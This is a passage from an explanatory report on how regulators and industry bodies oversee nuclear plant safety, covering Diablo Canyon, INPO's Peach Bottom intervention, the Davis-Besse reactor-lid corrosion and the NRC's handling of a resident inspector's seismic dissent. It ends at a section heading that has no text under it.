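The autonomous plants reported fewer than half as many events in 1982 and produced slightly more power, so they do not seem to have achieved safety by running less. *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations* (Marcus 1988), a second article on the same plants, reports that at the two plants that had obeyed the NRC by copying its model, the safety engineers worked in a temporary building in the parking lot and needed visitors' badges to enter the plant. A plant manager pointed to a huge stack of papers in his office and held his finger and thumb a quarter of an inch apart to show how many of the engineers' recommendations the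 plant had acted on. The older plants that had chosen to create a safety engineering group gave it much the same structure, but staff there said the plant accepted the group's advice and acted on it promptly.

The plants differed in safety before the new groups could have had much effect. The rule-bound plants already had nearly twice as many events as the others in 1981, and that year's record alone correctly predicts how 11 of the 13 plants responded. Marcus infers a vicious circle in which a plant with a poor record gets little latitude from the NRC, does exactly as it is told, and learns nothing. After he adjusted for the 1981 figures, the rule-bound plants still had about 40 more events each than the others in 1982. He accepts that this does not prove causation, and 13 plants are too few to settle the question.

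The measure also relies on plants to report these events themselves, so a plant that searches harder can look worse than a careless one. And plants did not always use their autonomy to do more. Two new plants put the five engineers into their existing quality assurance departments, which blurred the NRC's distinction between policing the rules and questioning them.

Still, four of the seven older plants in the sample went beyond what the NRC demanded, so Diablo Canyon was not alone. But the same regulator, with the same powers, got only grudging obedience from the plants that put their safety engineers in the parking lot, so a strong regulator was evidently not enough to make a plant exceed the rules. Marcus concludes that regulators should be wary of companies that obey to the letter, and that the plants with the worst records, which regulators are least willing to trust, may gain most from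 some freedom.

*The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989), a study of inspections at 17 plants, suggests that penalties are less important. Feinstein modeled how often violations occurred between inspections, allowing for violations that inspectors missed or that lasted from one inspection to the next. According to Nichols and colleagues, he found that a plant's technology predicted violations, but its owner's financial distress and earlier NRC sanctions did not.

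La Porte and Thomas object to Feinstein's assumption that managers want to conceal violations. They think it fits badly with his own finding that management style helps determine how often a plant breaks the rules. Their objection to his interpretation is fair, since a manager who gives inspectors a list of problems is not concealing them. But it does not refute the result about sanctions, which is hard to reconcile with the view that fear of fines keeps plants honest. One possible explanation is that the NRC punishes the worst plants most, which would hide any deterrent effect. Another is that managers fear delay more than fines, since the $50,000 fine over the pit equaled half an hour's revenue from one reactor.

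The evidence on whether a company's finances affect safety is mixed. Marcus, Nichols and colleagues (1990), in *Organization and Safety in Nuclear Power Plants*, found that plants with more major violations and more profitable owners in the early 1980s had fewer emergency reactor shutdowns from 1985 to 1987. They reasoned that violations reveal problems and profits pay for the repairs. Two years later, Nichols and colleagues warned that the method was highly unstable with so few observations, only 48 for shutdowns. Another study for the NRC, of 43 utilities, found no link between a company's finances when it applied to build a plant and the plant's later safety ratings, though the ratings came many years after the application.

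Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that the NRC tends to send less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. They estimate that doubling an inspector's experience raises the plant staff's scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. The effect is small, but they calculate that it would save the industry about $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue. It also lends some support to what Diablo Canyon staff told the Berkeley team, that they took more knowledgeable inspectors more seriously.

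### The same company's gas pipelines

PG&E also owned gas pipelines, and for these the California Public Utilities Commission both regulated safety and set prices. On the evening of September 9, 2010, a pipeline 30 inches across burst under a neighborhood in San Bruno, south of San Francisco. The rupture left a crater 72 feet long, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents (*Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011)). The explosion and fire killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes, the board's chair told a Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of the Honorable Deborah A.P. Hersman* (2011)).

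The NTSB found that PG&E's program for checking its pipelines had missed a defective section, which gave way when poorly planned electrical work at a terminal raised the pressure. A pressure test would probably have exposed the defect, but the state commission and the US Department of Transportation had both exempted existing pipelines from the testing requirement. In a press release included in NBC San Diego's *NTSB Faults PG&E for San Bruno*, Hersman said that PG&E had for years "exploited weaknesses in a lax system of oversight" and that regulators had "placed a blind trust" in the companies.

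The penalties were large but came late. In 2015 the state commission imposed $1.6 billion in penalties, more than half of which PG&E's shareholders had to spend on gas safety. In 2016 a federal jury convicted the company of violating pipeline safety rules and obstructing the NTSB's investigation, and a judge later fined it $3 million and put it on probation. At Diablo Canyon, the NRC had fined the company within four months of an inspector seeing the debris in the pit, before any pipe had broken.

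A resident inspector at Diablo Canyon also came across the gouged cooling pipe within months of the damage. The defective pipe section at San Bruno had been in the ground since 1956.

One company thus ended up in opposite corners of La Porte and Thomas's table. A company-wide culture at PG&E cannot explain both results, but a difference in regulators could. At Diablo Canyon, the state commission added to the outside incentives by making reliable output profitable, which required no knowledge of reactors. With the pipelines, it had to judge the quality of the company's safety work, and it trusted the company instead.

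But much else differed. The explosion came twenty-one years after the fieldwork, and PG&E's managers had changed. The nuclear staff worked in a division with its own senior vice president, largely at one site that an inspector could walk around. The gas network was thousands of miles of buried pipe, much of it decades old. A stopped reactor cost $2.4 million a day, so nuclear managers had a financial reason to prevent faults, which gas managers may not have had. How the cases were selected also matters, since the Berkeley team chose Diablo Canyon while it was running well, and investigators went to San Bruno because a pipeline had exploded there. Isolating the regulator's effect would require comparing similar facilities run by the same company in the same years under regulators of different strength.

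### What to look for in other cases

The evidence so far suggests that eight features of the relationship between operator and regulator might matter. A government can provide some of them by law or by spending more on inspectors. It has less control over how many operators an industry has, how much money they make, and whether their engineers share its view of the danger.

PG&E and the NRC could share that view without agreeing on every rule, as the dispute over the open hatch showed. They had the same idea of how the plant could fail and which equipment had to work if it did.

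Each feature could also fail to help, or do harm, and other cases can show whether it does.

| Feature | How it could improve safety | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous presence | Inspectors see work that never reaches a report | Inspectors on site miss a serious and visible problem |
| Access to operating data | Inspectors can check what managers tell them | The regulator has the data and does not act on them |
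| Lighter treatment of self-reported problems | Managers gain by searching and disclosing | Operators report small problems and hold back large ones |
| Power to impose costly delay | A hidden fault costs money before it causes an accident | The regulator hesitates to use the power because delay costs so much |
| Expertise the operator respects | Engineers take an inspector's doubts seriously | Operators perform just as well under inspectors they think ignorant |
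| An agreed model of safe operation | Both sides can concentrate on finding faults | Both sides make the same mistake |
| Money for safety | The operator can repair what it finds | Rich operators neglect safety as often as poor ones |
| Few operators per regulator | Inspectors get to know each operator well | Familiarity makes inspectors lenient |

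## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: industry inspectors with a government regulator behind them

Diablo Canyon had a second set of outside inspectors, paid for by the nuclear industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of engineers and managers, many borrowed from other plants, to evaluate every nuclear power plant in the United States. Every company licensed to run a plant has belonged to INPO since the institute began. INPO's standards often go beyond the government's rules, so some of the zeal the Berkeley researchers saw at Diablo Canyon may have come from other plant owners rather than from the NRC or the plant's own staff.

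### How INPO works

Plant owners founded INPO in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. The presidential commission that investigated the accident helped persuade them to police themselves. A press release of June 28, three months after the accident, said the new institute would cooperate with the NRC, according to a letter in the agency's files.

The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) includes INPO's own account of its work. INPO has a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and about 375 staff. Chief executives of the member companies sit on its board. About a third of its technical staff are plant employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and it expected to borrow another 650 people for shorter assignments in 2025. The borrowed employees know the work they are inspecting, and they take ideas back to their own plants.

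INPO visits each plant about every two years. For a full review, 18 to 25 people examine everything from maintenance and chemistry to leadership, and watch control room crews handle simulated emergencies. The team then meets the company's chief executive and lists the weaknesses the company has to fix. It often adds impressions that it cannot fully document, so that executives can act before results get worse. It also gives the plant a single rating from 1, which means excellent, to 5, which means that "the margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced", according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The ratings grew out of a 1983 workshop at which INPO gave each chief executive a set of indicators for the company's plants.

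Since 2014 INPO has also followed each plant's data between visits. One person watches about six plants, and their managers receive a summary twice a quarter. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, says that a plant with three reactors can compare them with one another, and that its head office can compare performance across the whole industry.

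INPO keeps the ratings confidential, but chief executives have learned each other's. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on more than one hundred interviews, describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the chief executives every company's score, so those with poor ratings had to sit among people whose businesses their plants were endangering.

A poor rating can also raise what a company pays for insurance, because INPO gives its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the owners' collective insurer. If a company ignores INPO, INPO's president can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would make insurance harder to get. INPO reported in 2007 that it had never needed to do this.

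Training is reviewed separately. A board of five people, no more than two of them from utilities, accredits each plant's training for jobs such as reactor operator and radiation protection technician. The board can put a program on probation or withdraw its accreditation.

INPO tells a company when it finds something that federal rules require the company to report. If the company does not report it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

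### Why plant owners would police one another

Rees's title refers to the owners' dependence on each other. A serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each owner depended on the competence of companies it did not control. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) gives a later example. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan halted an expected revival of nuclear construction in the United States and spurred Germany to close its reactors.

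Suppose an accident would cost the plant's owner $5 billion and each of 50 other owners $200 million in new requirements, lost output and canceled projects. The other owners would lose $10 billion in total, twice as much as the plant's owner. Left to itself, the plant's owner would weigh only its own $5 billion against the cost of preventing the accident. No other owner would lose enough to justify inspecting the plant on its own, but together they have good reason to pay for an organization that will.

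Shared danger gives owners a reason to press a careless company to improve, but the company may still have no reason to listen. In Rees's account, peer pressure worked because the NRC could step in when that pressure failed. An executive who could tolerate other executives' disapproval still had to worry that the NRC could close the plant. On this view, INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC's power, so INPO could not have replaced the NRC.

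### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down the two reactors it ran at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania because control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The night shift had been sleeping on the job for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. At least twice, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once, the paper reported in *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

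INPO had been warning the company for more than two years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to a committee of the company's board on January 11, 1988, now in the NRC's files. The NRC had also been warning the company, and in June 1986 fined it $200,000 for a series of operators' errors, according to the NRC's enforcement history.

| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 1984–85 | Told the chief executive that performance was declining | Also pressed the company to improve during 1985 |
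| Winter 1985–86 | Gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating | Was preparing a critical assessment |
| Spring and summer 1986 | Raised operators' errors with the chief executive in private | Published the assessment and fined the company |
| Fall 1986 | Raised the rating to 4 | Sent its chairman to meet the chief executive in private |
| March 1987 | | Ordered the shutdown |
| Fall 1987 | Gave the plant a 5 again | Rejected the company's claim that the trouble lay mainly at the plant |
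| January 1988 | Wrote to the board of directors | |

INPO's early diagnosis was good. In January 1985 it told the chief executive that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront or correct their staff, and that plant managers expected head office to undermine them if they tried. But neither INPO's visiting teams nor the NRC's resident inspectors discovered that the operators were sleeping. In late 1986 the company had hired six General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw and, when that had no effect, went to the NRC.

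The dispute continued after the shutdown. In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan, and Pate told the board's committee that the plan might well satisfy the agency but any improvements were unlikely to last. Managers were blaming the operators for a problem that Pate traced to head office. When an INPO team presented more bad findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why the team was telling him this when the company had just reorganized. In December the company at first refused to show INPO the files from its own investigation. The files contained allegations that everyone in the control room had once been asleep and that operators had held rubber band fights there.

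In his January letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He complained that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at head office seemed to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the heads of the NRC. The company did send the NRC a copy, with a covering letter in which it accepted responsibility but said Pate had raised "no new substantive issues".

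The company's president resigned on February 3, after the letter became public, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In March the company named a new president and a new head of nuclear operations and announced that its chief executive would retire, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). In April the new leaders told the agency that the shutdown order had been necessary, as the NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988) records. The NRC allowed the plant to restart a year later. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, or about $10 million a month.

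The case supports Rees's view that INPO needed the NRC behind it. Two years of private warnings and bad ratings did not change how the company ran the plant, but the NRC's warnings and fine had not worked either. Both organizations made more progress once the plant was closed and losing money, which suggests that the power to stop a plant mattered more than who gave the advice. INPO's particular contribution was probably to take its criticism past the executives to the directors. They could have dismissed criticism from a government agency as excessive caution, but this came from an organization run by other nuclear companies.

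Pate also objected to the company's plans for extra checks on the operators, including quality inspectors on every shift and several new review groups. He thought that so many watchers would undermine the managers who were meant to be in charge, and that the General Electric engineers had probably made the operators behave worse. His view is hard to reconcile with Diablo Canyon, where overlapping review units seemed to be a strength, and with Peach Bottom, where the engineers, who were outsiders on shift, exposed the sleeping.

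### Secrecy, independence and measurement

People living near Peach Bottom could not have known in January 1986 that INPO had given the plant its lowest rating, and the plant ran for almost fifteen more months. INPO defends its secrecy by arguing that plant employees speak frankly only if they trust it to use what they say privately and constructively, and that it would learn less if outsiders could misuse its reports. This is plausible for a technician describing a colleague's mistake but less convincing for senior executives, since Philadelphia Electric's executives were defensive with INPO in private and the president left only after the criticism became public. INPO could perhaps publish the ratings and still protect what individuals tell it, though companies might then fight harder over each rating.

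INPO also depends on the companies it judges. They pay for it, lend it staff, help write its standards and supply its directors. By 2007 it had not given any plant a 5 for over a decade, which could mean that plants had improved or that INPO had become more lenient. INPO does have an advisory council of outsiders, and it does not lobby for nuclear power. The shared-consequences argument also implies that owners should want strict ratings, at least of one another. Pate's letter is good evidence that INPO could be harsh with a member, but the NRC had already closed the plant when he wrote it.

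INPO's benefits are also difficult to measure. In the early 1980s a typical American plant produced 63 percent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 percent and most plants had no such shutdowns, and by the end of 2024 median output was above 93 percent. But the NRC was also tightening its oversight after Three Mile Island, and operators were gaining experience. Every owner joined INPO, so there are no American non-members to compare with. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modeled INPO's effects and found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Those are measures of reliability, and they are weaker evidence about the chance of a rare, severe accident.

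Michael King, the NRC's top staff official, said in the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), the transcript of a conference session, that INPO had sometimes spotted a plant's decline before the government did. The plant was still meeting every federal requirement at that stage, so a regulator that checks compliance would have had little to object to.

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman said it would have to supplement strong federal regulation, not replace it (Claims Journal, 2010). According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission had doubts about copying INPO because only 26 utilities owned the country's nuclear plants, while the oil industry had many more companies and more varied technology. Oil executives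 also worried about revealing proprietary techniques. Some people have proposed a similar body for AI companies, which might have the same worry.

### How far the NRC relies on INPO now

The NRC uses operating data that INPO collects and accepts that the accrediting board's standards meet the agency's training rule. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that in this area the agency has "delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak, to INPO". The two organizations' leaders meet every year. INPO's president, Robert Willard, said at the 2026 conference that INPO had not been very open with the NRC 13 years earlier and now shares much more of its view of the industry's performance.

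The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections, and said at the conference that the work of plant owners and INPO gives him confidence in the changes. He used to work for a nuclear utility and for the international association of plant operators' Atlanta center, which INPO runs. He therefore knows INPO well, but people who study regulatory capture worry about such close connections.

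If Rees is right, INPO can take over only some of the NRC's work. The NRC could inspect less and still keep its power to close a plant, which may be what INPO most needs from it. But the NRC has to know when to use that power. At Peach Bottom it found out from a tip, which it could not have counted on getting.

Membership is also voluntary, and new companies have less reason to join than the owners of 1979 did. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal program to test new reactor designs had joined INPO's program for suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, hoped to join. Aalo Atomics thought it was too early to commit before knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. A startup may have little to lose beyond its investors' money, but an accident at its reactor could still hurt every established owner. Insurers consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to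 cover a reactor and how much to charge, which may lead some of these companies to join.

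## When close oversight failed: Davis-Besse and the seismic dispute at Diablo Canyon

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's steel lid. NRC resident inspectors had worked at the plant during the years when the hole was probably growing. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the GAO, Congress's audit agency, called the hole the most serious safety issue to face the country's commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island. A decade later, a resident inspector at Diablo Canyon did warn about earthquakes, but the NRC overruled him. Both plants had the close, constant oversight that had impressed the Berkeley researchers in 1989.

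### How acid ate through the reactor lid

The lid, or vessel head, is a carbon steel cap about 6 inches thick that weighs 80 tons. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, passed through the lid at Davis-Besse to guide the control rods. The pressurized cooling water underneath contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode carbon steel, so the inside of the lid has a thin stainless steel lining. Some of the nozzles cracked, water leaked onto the unprotected top of the lid, and the acid ate down into the steel.

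*Davis-Besse* (Arora, 2013) reproduces the December 2002 report on the case by the NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell. The hole in the lid was about 5 inches long, 4 to 5 inches wide and 6 inches deep. At the bottom, only the lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, still held back the water. The lining was not designed to bear that pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated, with many caveats, that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

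NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, later commissioned an analysis for a dispute with its insurer. That analysis estimated the time at as little as a few weeks, and the NRC learned of it from its resident inspectors in 2007. If it was right, some of the earlier warnings were unrelated to the hole. But FirstEnergy had money at stake, and the analysis contradicted the company's earlier investigation. Rust was also turning up in the plant's air filters by 1999, which fits the longer estimate better.

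### What the inspectors saw

The NRC's staff knew of several signs that something was leaking and corroding, as GAO found.

| Sign | What happened | Why the NRC did not pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained loss of cooling water | After a repair in 1999 it ran at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, against 0.06 or less before mid-1998 | The limit was 1 gallon a minute |
| Acid deposits in the air coolers | Staff cleaned the coolers 28 times from late 1998 to May 2001, after seldom needing to before | The plant had made the cleaning routine |
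| Clogged radiation monitors | Filters that usually lasted a month clogged hundreds of times, some with rust | Inspectors thought the company understood the problem and would fix it |
| Rust-colored deposits on the lid | A company official said he showed a resident inspector photographs in 2000 | The company planned to clean the lid |

The leakage limit could not have revealed the problem. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, or 36 gallons a day, which is one-fortieth of what the rule allowed.

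The resident told GAO that he did not recall the photographs, but that they would not have worried him. He did not know what rust and acid on the lid might mean, and he assumed the company would deal with them before restarting. Working notes in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) record that neither resident had received training on boric acid. The company then left some of the deposits in place because the restart schedule limited how much work the staff could do, but its records stated that it had cleaned the lid. Two years later workers removed about 900 pounds of the deposits.

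The residents were present and had access to the data, but unlike others in the agency, they did not know enough to interpret what they saw. According to the task force's report, summarized by the NRC (2002), tests had shown that boric acid could eat up to about 4 inches of steel a year, at leaks too small for the plants' instruments to measure. But the NRC and the industry had agreed in 1993 that severe damage to a lid was unlikely. They expected escaping water to flash into steam and leave harmless dry crystals, and inspections to find a leak long before it did much damage. An agreed model of safe operation helped the NRC and PG&E concentrate on finding faults, but at Davis-Besse the model that the NRC and the industry shared was wrong.

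Information also did not get far up the NRC's management chain. In *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004), the inspector general explained that a resident inspector had told his regional manager about adverse conditions at the plant, but other managers never heard about them. The company's report on the deposits did not reach even the regional manager. Collins (2004), replying for the NRC's staff in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, accepted that the case was "an institutional failure", not just a failure by inspectors.

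### A good reputation

The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer in the years when the hole was probably growing. NRC managers therefore spent little time on Davis-Besse when they reviewed the region's plants, and sent their staff to plants with known problems. The NRC had no senior project engineer for Davis-Besse for almost all of the year to June 1998, or from September 1999 to May 2000, a period that included the refueling when the company photographed the lid. With fewer inspections and questions, the NRC was less likely to find anything that would change its opinion.

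The NRC already had one reason to doubt the plant, because in 1999 it had cited FirstEnergy for a violation after boric acid corroded several bolts on a valve. The company promised to improve its program for controlling acid corrosion. Inspectors approved the improvements it had made and those it planned, but never checked whether it made the planned ones.

At Diablo Canyon in 1989, managers searched for problems partly because they expected inspectors to find any they missed. That incentive disappears if inspectors take the company's word that a problem is fixed. The NRC complained that GAO had not acknowledged how heavily the NRC must rely on companies for complete and accurate information. GAO added the point to its report but still thought the NRC should not rely too heavily on that information.

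### The shutdown order that the NRC did not issue

The NRC had one chance to find the hole sooner. In early 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina discovered cracks running around some of its nozzles. A crack along the length of a nozzle leaks, but a crack that goes all the way around can let the pressure shoot the nozzle out of the lid. That August the NRC asked the 12 plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31, which required a shutdown, or explain why they could safely wait. By mid-November only Davis-Besse had neither agreed nor received an extension. It wanted to wait for its refueling on March 30, 2002, although cracks had been found in all six other reactors of the same make.

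The NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant by December 31. In the covering memo, the head of the reactor office called it "unacceptable" for a plant to run past that date without the inspection, and the agency's lawyers had no objection. The order went to the five commissioners on November 21. About six days later, a senior NRC manager telephoned FirstEnergy's president, explained the order's status, and asked what the company could offer to avoid it.

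FirstEnergy offered to shut down on February 16, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and have an operator ready to respond to a leak. One NRC official later dismissed the measures as "window dressing". Staff thought the operator was the most useful measure, but the NRC learned only after accepting the offer that FirstEnergy had meant to give the job to someone with other duties.

The staff who considered the offer on November 28 voted twice. In the first vote, three of them wanted to go ahead with the order. A manager then asked whether anyone thought a nozzle was likely to come out before February 16, and nobody did. The NRC dropped the order because of that second vote. But the draft order had said that the NRC could not be reasonably sure the plant was safe without an inspection, which did not require an accident to be likely. The second vote thus moved the burden of proof from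 the company, where it belonged, to the staff.

The inspector general concluded that the NRC had informally begun to demand "absolute proof" of a safety problem before closing a plant. Nobody could prove that a nozzle was leaking without shutting the reactor down to look. Officials also worried about defending a shutdown order in court, but they did not need an order, because FirstEnergy's president had told the agency that the company would close the plant voluntarily if the NRC's experts remained unconvinced.

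The inspector general's most contested finding was that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. Electricity deregulation had shifted more of the cost of a shutdown from customers to shareholders, and the NRC had made it a formal goal to reduce unnecessary burdens on companies. The staff had chosen December 31 for convenience, so they struggled to answer when the commissioners' assistants asked why a plant that was safe that day would be unsafe in the first week of January.

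The commissioners unanimously rejected the finding. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that the staff considered cost only after agreeing that a short delay raised no significant safety concern. The NRC's request had always allowed companies to argue for a later date, and the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by a hole that nobody at the agency knew about. He accepted that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure that they and FirstEnergy understood the promised measures the same way. The staff took a year to write down their reasons, and GAO found nothing in the files to support or refute the claim about cost.

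The staff had also estimated the risk. They multiplied the yearly chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a serious leak by the chance that such a leak would damage the core:

1/50 × 1/370 = 1/18,500 a year

Under its own guidance, the NRC would generally refuse a license change that added more than 1 in 100,000 a year to the risk, and this increase was more than five times that limit. NRC officials answered that the plant would run that way for only seven weeks and that they had accepted higher temporary risks elsewhere. In its reply to GAO, the NRC (2004) said it was "not factually correct" that the risk had exceeded accepted levels. GAO's consultants made the more basic objection that the estimate was too low because it left out corrosion of the lid, and so uncertain that it was of questionable value.

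Meserve has a point, because the seven-week delay did not cause the hole and an order would have rested on fears about cracks. But the delay used up some of the time the lid had left. FirstEnergy's original date of March 30 was only about two weeks before the earliest date the NRC later thought the lid might have failed. Workers noticed the hole, which the inspection had not directly revealed, because a nozzle tipped over while they were repairing it.

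### Penalties and changes

In 2005 the NRC proposed a $5.45 million fine, its largest up to then. In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. It accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant running past the end of 2001. The plant's two-year closure had already cost about $640 million, roughly nineteen times the two penalties combined.

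The NRC ordered closer examination of reactor lids, trained inspectors on boric acid, and told the inspectors stationed at plants to report twice a year on trends in equipment problems. It rejected two of GAO's recommendations. It thought it already had enough guidance on when to close a plant, and it argued that looking for early signs of decline in how a company runs its plant would mean taking part in management, which is not a regulator's job. GAO replied that the NRC could analyze such signs without telling anyone how to manage.

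### Michael Peck's dissent at Diablo Canyon

At Davis-Besse the residents said too little. Michael Peck, the senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, put his objections in writing for three years.

In 2008 PG&E told the NRC about a newly discovered fault, the Shoreline fault, just off the coast by the plant. In 2011 it reported that this and two other local faults could shake the plant harder than the earthquake used in its basic safety analysis. Every plant's license rests on such an analysis, which has to show that essential equipment would survive the largest credible earthquake. Diablo Canyon also had a second analysis, for the Hosgri fault, which oil company geologists had found offshore while the plant was under construction. PG&E had argued that the Hosgri did not have to be considered, the NRC had argued that it did, and they compromised on this separate evaluation.

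| | Basic analysis | Hosgri evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest shaking, as a share of gravity | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Methods | More conservative | Less conservative |
| Calculated stress on equipment | Higher | Lower |
| Place in the license, according to Peck | The plant's official limit | An exception for one fault |

The shaking from the three faults fell between the two figures. PG&E used the Hosgri evaluation to conclude that all the safety equipment would still work. In *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, Peck argues that PG&E compared only the shaking, when the methods mattered just as much. The Hosgri evaluation also assumed that no accident or fire would happen at the same time as the earthquake. Peck thought that under the stricter methods, parts of the reactor's cooling system would exceed their stress limits. The license would then require PG&E to shut down both reactors unless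 the NRC formally granted an exemption.

Peck wrote this up as a violation in two inspection reports in 2011. He says regional managers took it out both times. He formally objected to his own report, and the agency replied that it could not fully judge the equipment until it had ruled on PG&E's request to change the license. In 2012 its reviewers decided the Hosgri methods were unsuitable for the basic analysis, and PG&E withdrew the request. An NRC manager then asked the company to add the Shoreline results to the plant's safety report anyway.

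In July 2013 Peck filed a formal dissent, known at the NRC as a *Differing Professional Opinion*, on the plant's seismic issues. It called for the reactors to stay shut until PG&E either showed that the equipment met the limits or obtained an exemption. Peck did not claim the plant was in immediate danger, but he compared its position to that of Fukushima in 2004, when a seismologist found the sea wall was too low and nobody treated the finding as urgent because a large tsunami seemed improbable.

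The NRC answered that engineers had already evaluated the plant for stronger shaking than the new faults could produce, which gave "reasonable assurance of safety". A review panel ruled in May 2014 that PG&E had met every requirement. The panel treated the Hosgri evaluation as one of the plant's official limits, so PG&E did not need a license change or a new assessment of its equipment. Peck appealed, and that September the agency told him he was wrong to treat the Hosgri evaluation as outside the license.

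The NRC's position is reasonable on the physical question. If the plant can survive the Hosgri earthquake, a weaker one nearby should not wreck it, and closing two reactors over which analysis counts would be disproportionate. But this position assumes that the Hosgri methods are good enough, and the agency's own reviewers had just declined to accept them for this purpose. Peck (2014), in *How the NRC got it wrong on Diablo Canyon*, also calls the panel's reasoning circular. When he asked for its basis, the chairman pointed him to a passage in the safety report that PG&E had revised in September 2013, after the NRC asked it to add the Shoreline fault.

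Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists took Peck's side. *Diablo Canyon* (Lochbaum, 2014) cited internal emails from February 2012 in which NRC staff planned to reject PG&E's request. Lochbaum also searched four decades of records and found no other case in which the agency had let a plant run with similar earthquake questions unresolved. In March 1979 it had shut down several reactors over such questions. *Seismic Shift* (Lochbaum, 2013) went further than Peck and questioned whether even the Hosgri figure was high enough. He said an NRC analysis implied about a one-in-six chance of stronger shaking over the plant's 40-year life.

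Peck could not appeal the 2014 decision any further inside the agency, and the reactors kept running. PG&E later planned to close them when their licenses expired in 2024 and 2025, but a 2022 state law made it possible for them to run until 2030.

### Capture, and what a resident's opinion is worth

There is some evidence of capture at Davis-Besse. One NRC manager told the inspector general that a shutdown order would weaken confidence in the nuclear industry's ability to make the right decisions. That should not be a regulator's concern. But the agency was following a published policy when it weighed the company's costs, and it kept the plant closed for two years once it knew about the hole. A simpler problem was that the agency shared the company's mistaken belief about boric acid, which an entirely independent regulator could also have done.

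Diablo Canyon is harder to judge. Lochbaum's comparison with other plants suggests that it received special treatment. But the dispute could also be an honest disagreement about a license that an old compromise had left unclear. Peck did not question the agency's good faith when he wrote that it had "carefully considered" his recommendations.

Either way, the NRC's main protection against capture was to limit how long resident inspectors stay at one plant, and that targeted the wrong people. Peck had been at Diablo Canyon for five years and was tougher on PG&E than the regional managers who edited his reports. The Davis-Besse residents needed training more than replacement.

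In 1989 managers at Diablo Canyon would change a procedure because a resident inspector said he "hoped for" it. Peck's experience suggests that a resident can have more influence over the plant than over the NRC. The agency heard his dissent at its highest levels and published it along with its answer, but the people who heard him worked for the agency whose decision he was disputing. He had asked the panel to get an opinion from the NRC's lawyers, since the argument was about what the license required, but as far as he knew, it never did.

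## How much inspection a well-run plant needs: the Reactor Oversight Process from 2000 to 2026

The NRC began judging plants under the Reactor Oversight Process in 2000, two years before workers found the hole in Davis-Besse's reactor lid. It still does, but in March 2026 it voted to cut the inspections that every plant receives by 38 percent, mainly because plants have performed well for so long. At Diablo Canyon in 1989, close inspection seemed to be one of the reasons for good performance. If that holds more widely, a plant's good record is weak evidence of how it would perform with less inspection.

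### How the process works

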